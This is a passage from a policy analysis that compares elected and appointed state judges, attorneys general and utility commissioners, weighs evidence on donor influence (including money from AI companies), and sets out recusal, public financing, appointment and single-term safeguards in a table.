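Choi and colleagues compared the work of 408 state high court judges from 1998 to 2000. Elected judges wrote more opinions. Courts in other states cited appointed judges' opinions more often, which suggests those opinions were better, but this citation advantage was too small to make up for the elected judges' larger output. Choi and colleagues argued that elected judges behave like politicians serving local voters, while appointed judges behave like professionals who want other lawyers' respect.

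They also measured independence by counting how often judges wrote opinions opposing colleagues from their own party. Judges in partisan elections had the highest average score, but almost none of the differences between groups were statistically significant. These results are a reason to doubt that appointment makes judges independent of their party. They are little help in assessing donors' influence, since a Republican judge can disagree with Republican colleagues and still favour the businesses that paid for the campaign.

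*The Performance of Elected Officials* (Ash and MacLeod, 2016) followed state supreme courts from 1947 to 1994, when many states changed how they chose judges. Judges who won nonpartisan elections or were chosen through merit commissions wrote better opinions than judges who won partisan elections, as measured by how often later judges cited those opinions. A state might reasonably want better opinions, but they don't show that a judge is impartial, because a well-argued opinion can still favour a donor.

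Removing party labels may also do little to make judges less partisan. *Partisanship, Election Reform and Decision-Making in the North Carolina Supreme Court* (Beal, 2013) compared that court's rulings from 1995 to 2004 with those from 2005 to 2011, after the state had switched to nonpartisan elections. The justices did not become less partisan after the switch and, if anything, became more so.

The reform had partisan origins. Republicans had won every supreme court seat on the ballot in 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 the court's Republican majority overturned the Democratic legislature's map of election districts. The Democrats removed the party labels later that year, and North Carolina has since restored them. The 2002 law also introduced public financing, so Beal could not separate the effects of the two changes, and a master's thesis on one court is not conclusive evidence for other states.

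### Elected utility commissioners and the price of power

The evidence for electing officials is strongest for utility commissioners. Early research found little difference between elected and appointed commissions, and *The selection of public utility commissioners* (Boyes and McDowell, 1989) described "a great many studies" with that result. Those studies mostly compared states at a single point in time.

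*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002) summarises later work by Besley and Stephen Coate, who compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1997 in 40 states that kept the same method of choosing commissioners throughout. After adjusting for costs and other differences between the states, they found that households in states with elected commissioners paid about $60 a year less at 1992 prices, or roughly $140 today. Elected commissioners were also less likely to let companies pass higher costs on to customers.

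Besley and Coate's explanation is that a single vote for governor has to cover many issues. When the governor appoints the commission, people vote on taxes, schools and other issues, and few vote on electricity. Utilities care most about electricity, so a candidate for governor can promise them a friendly commissioner and lose hardly any votes. When voters elect the commissioner directly, electricity is the main issue, and a candidate who promises to favor utilities loses more votes.

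There are several reasons for caution:

- States with elected commissioners had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, so households may have paid for some of the savings through lower investment in the network.
- States did not choose their methods at random. Later research found that they were more likely to adopt elections when cheap ways of generating power were available, which could make elections look better than they are. The link with lower prices survived an adjustment for this.
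- The data end before *Citizens United* and before data centres became a major issue.

A more recent study, *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?*, looked at natural gas as well as electricity and found some evidence that elected commissioners favour consumers.

Donors contribute even where prices are lower. Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee* examined contributions to 54 commissioners who won election in the ten years to 2023, in nine of the ten states that elect them. Fossil fuel and electric utility interests gave more than a third of the contributions of $250 or more, totaling over $13.5 million, or about $250,000 per commissioner. These industries evidently think that contributing to elected commissioners is worth the money, though their opponents may win votes that the contributions can't.

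In a dispute over a data centre's power line, Besley's results suggest that an elected commissioner will tend to favour households. This would reassure people who worry about AI money, but a developer could fairly object.

Companies can influence appointed commissions in other ways. Michael Peevey, a former president of the utility Southern California Edison, led California's appointed commission for more than a decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023), he left in 2014 amid allegations of a cozy relationship with another utility, PG&E. The public later learned that he had held secret talks with Edison about how much its shareholders should pay for the early closure of a nuclear plant. According to an opinion article in the trade publication Utility Dive, Ohio prosecutors charged the utility FirstEnergy with bribing politicians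 to put a friendly lobbyist in charge of the state's commission.

Those are extreme cases, but legal contributions may work in a similar way. The increase in utility profits that Van Orden found was concentrated in states where legislators help choose the commissioners. Elected commissioners come from other elected offices more often than appointed ones do, and from the industry less often.

### Attorneys general and their next job

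No published study appears to compare how elected and appointed attorneys general treat companies that give money. *Does Method Matter?* compared their later careers. Comparing their decisions would be difficult because only seven states do not elect their attorney general, and those seven give the choice to three different kinds of body.

Besley and Coate's reasoning about single votes favours election when an office deals with one subject, so it gives only a little guidance on attorneys general. An attorney general handles crime, consumer fraud, antitrust and lawsuits against the federal government, so a voter cannot use one vote to express an opinion on chatbots alone. Electing an attorney general separately should therefore have a smaller advantage than electing a utility commission separately.

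Election makes attorneys general more independent of the governor. In Michigan, where the governor appoints the utility commission, Attorney General Dana Nessel challenged the commission's approval of power for an OpenAI campus. An attorney general appointed by that governor would have had a reason not to challenge it. But appointed attorneys general sometimes act against AI companies. Alaska's, for example, joined the states that wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach.

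Neither method prevents an attorney general from working for the companies after leaving office. At least 56 American law firms now have a "state AG practice", a team that represents companies in their dealings with attorneys general. Of the 194 attorneys general who served for at least two years between 1991 and 2020, 25 went on to work at a firm with such a team. The share rose from 6.8 percent of those who left office before 2005 to 17.9 percent of those who left later. If we include other large law firms, the share rose from 28.4 to 34.9 percent.

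Elected and appointed attorneys general were about equally likely to join such firms, although there were too few appointed ones to detect a modest difference. Attorneys general who had run for higher office and lost were more likely to join them. An official who has lost a race for governor may seem to have no donors to please but may still have future clients in mind.

The prospect of a later job could make an attorney general either stricter or more lenient. A lenient one might hope a grateful company will become a client, while a strict one demonstrates expertise to law firms and creates demand for lawyers who understand the office. Attorneys general who had started more lawsuits jointly with other states were not clearly more or less likely to join a firm, so career records don't show which motive is stronger.

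In interviews in 2018 and 2019, sixteen current and former attorneys general and members of their staff mostly described the firms as useful, because former officials knew what a state wanted and helped companies to comply or settle faster. They said direct requests to drop an investigation were unusual but sometimes happened. One staff lawyer described a subtler influence, in which a friendly former colleague knows the office is short of staff and presses it to settle at the right moment. Most of the sixteen had a professional interest in giving a favourable account, so the staff lawyer's admission deserves extra weight.

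A state could bar former attorneys general from representing clients before their old office for a few years. This would cost little and would work for both elected and appointed officials. It would not stop a former attorney general from advising a client privately, or a former deputy from contacting the office on the client's behalf.

### The case for keeping elections

The people who introduced judicial elections wanted to protect judges from politicians. Mississippi became the first state to elect all its judges in 1832, and by 1865 twenty-four of the thirty-four states did so. Shepherd quotes David Davis, a delegate to Illinois's 1847 constitutional convention, who preferred judges to be "weather-cocks of public sentiment" rather than "instruments of power" carrying out the orders of the legislature and the governor. Shepherd's results suggest that the danger Davis described was real.

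The argument is especially relevant to AI money, because a governor with wide powers of appointment is an efficient target. The governor of New Jersey, with the state senate's approval, chooses the attorney general, the utility regulators and the judges. A group that wanted to influence all three kinds of official could concentrate its spending on the governor's race, whereas it would have to spend on many races if voters elected them. Leading the Future's support for Byron Donalds in Florida had some of the same advantage.

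Elections also give voters a way to act when an official appears to favour a donor, as they did in Georgia's utility races. If an appointed commission approves a bad contract, voters have to punish the governor, who may be popular for other reasons or unable to run again. Elected officials can also claim that the public chose them. In *The Assault on the Assaulters of Judicial Elections*, Lee Epstein accepts that elections may give courts legitimacy but argues that other disadvantages remain.

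Accountability is a weaker argument for electing judges than for electing the other two officials. Kang and Shepherd cite surveys in which Americans say they want elected judges to follow the law strictly and defend constitutional rights more than they want them to serve a party or an ideology. Voters cannot easily tell whether a judge follows the law and defends those rights. They see the outcomes of a few famous cases and advertisements that outside groups have usually paid for.

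### One long term

In their 2023 book, Kang and Shepherd propose that state supreme court justices serve a single long term. Voters could still elect them, but nobody could offer or withhold money for a re-election campaign. This would remove the biasing effect but not the selection effect, because donors could still help choose who got the seat.

Their follow-up study weakens the case for the change. Its estimate of the bias is less than a third of the book's, so a single term would leave about 85 percent of the link between money and votes in place. The smaller gain still matters in close cases, but it makes a constitutional amendment harder to justify.

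A longer term would also make each seat more valuable to donors. Suppose a state replaces six-year terms with a single fourteen-year term, and each justice hears forty business cases a year. A winning candidate would then decide 560 cases instead of 240. Elections would be less frequent, but each would be for an open seat, with no incumbent whose familiar name discourages rivals. Spending per race would probably rise, so the selection effect could grow while the biasing effect shrank.

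Kang and Shepherd's evidence comes from justices who had to retire at around seventy, most of them near the end of their careers. A justice who starts a fourteen-year term at 45 would leave at 59 and might want to become a law firm partner, work as an arbitrator or hold another public office. Companies that once mattered as donors could then matter as employers or clients. A state could reduce this risk with a minimum age, a full pension or a waiting period before former justices can represent clients in state courts.

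Appointing judges for a single term would avoid both campaigns and reappointment. Massachusetts and New Hampshire come close, since their appointed judges serve until seventy. Shepherd concluded that judges may be independent only when they need not worry about keeping their seats, and recommended either permanent tenure or merit selection with very high retention rates. In her data, the few judges with permanent tenure sided with the government less often than the others, although the difference could be due to chance. With a single term, the governor's initial choice would still matter a great deal, and voters could not remove a judge who turned out badly.

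Single terms would do less to keep attorneys general impartial. An attorney general who cannot run again can still run for governor, and needs donors for that race too. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of utility commissioners, many of whom come from other elected offices. An honest commissioner with only one term would also have less reason to listen to households, whose votes appear to be why elected commissioners keep prices down.

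### The safeguards compared

The four remedies differ in how hard they are to adopt and to undo. A legislature can pass a recusal rule or a public financing programme and repeal it a few years later. Appointment and single terms usually require a constitutional amendment, so a state that adopts one on weak evidence may be unable to correct a mistake for decades. The evidence column doesn't reflect this difference, because it covers only whether a safeguard changes decisions.

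| Safeguard and office | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Evidence | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal: judges | A ruling by a judge whose large donor is in the case | Donors who are not parties, and outside spending under most rules | None on rulings | Court rule or statute |
| Recusal: attorneys general | A decision about the official's own donor | Investigations that the office never opens | None | Statute giving the decision to someone independent |
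| Recusal: commissioners | A vote on a donor's contract or power line | General rate cases, and money given before the dispute began | None | Statute or commission rule |
| Public financing: judges | Most dependence on direct gifts | Outside spending | Modest: one small study in North Carolina | Statute and regular funding |
| Public financing: attorneys general | Most dependence on direct gifts | Independent spending, including by DAGA and RAGA | None | Statute and regular funding |
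| Public financing: commissioners | Direct gifts from utilities and developers | Outside spending | None | Statute and regular funding |
| Appointment: judges | Campaign donors | The governor's or legislators' donors, and pressure before reappointment | Fair: signs of a new bias toward the government | Usually a constitutional amendment |
| Appointment: attorneys general | Campaign donors | The governor's donors, and later jobs at law firms | None | Usually a constitutional amendment |
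| Appointment: commissioners | Campaign donors | The governor's or legislators' donors, and ties to the industry | Fair: prices were lower under election | Statute in some states, amendment in others |
| Single term: judges | Pressure from the next campaign | Selection, gratitude and later jobs | Fair on direction, weak on size: two studies by one pair of authors | Usually a constitutional amendment |
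| Single term: attorneys general | Pressure to win the same office again | Races for governor, and later jobs at law firms | None | Usually a constitutional amendment |
| Single term: commissioners | Pressure to win the same office again | Selection, later jobs, and less reason to listen to households | None | Statute in some states, amendment in others |
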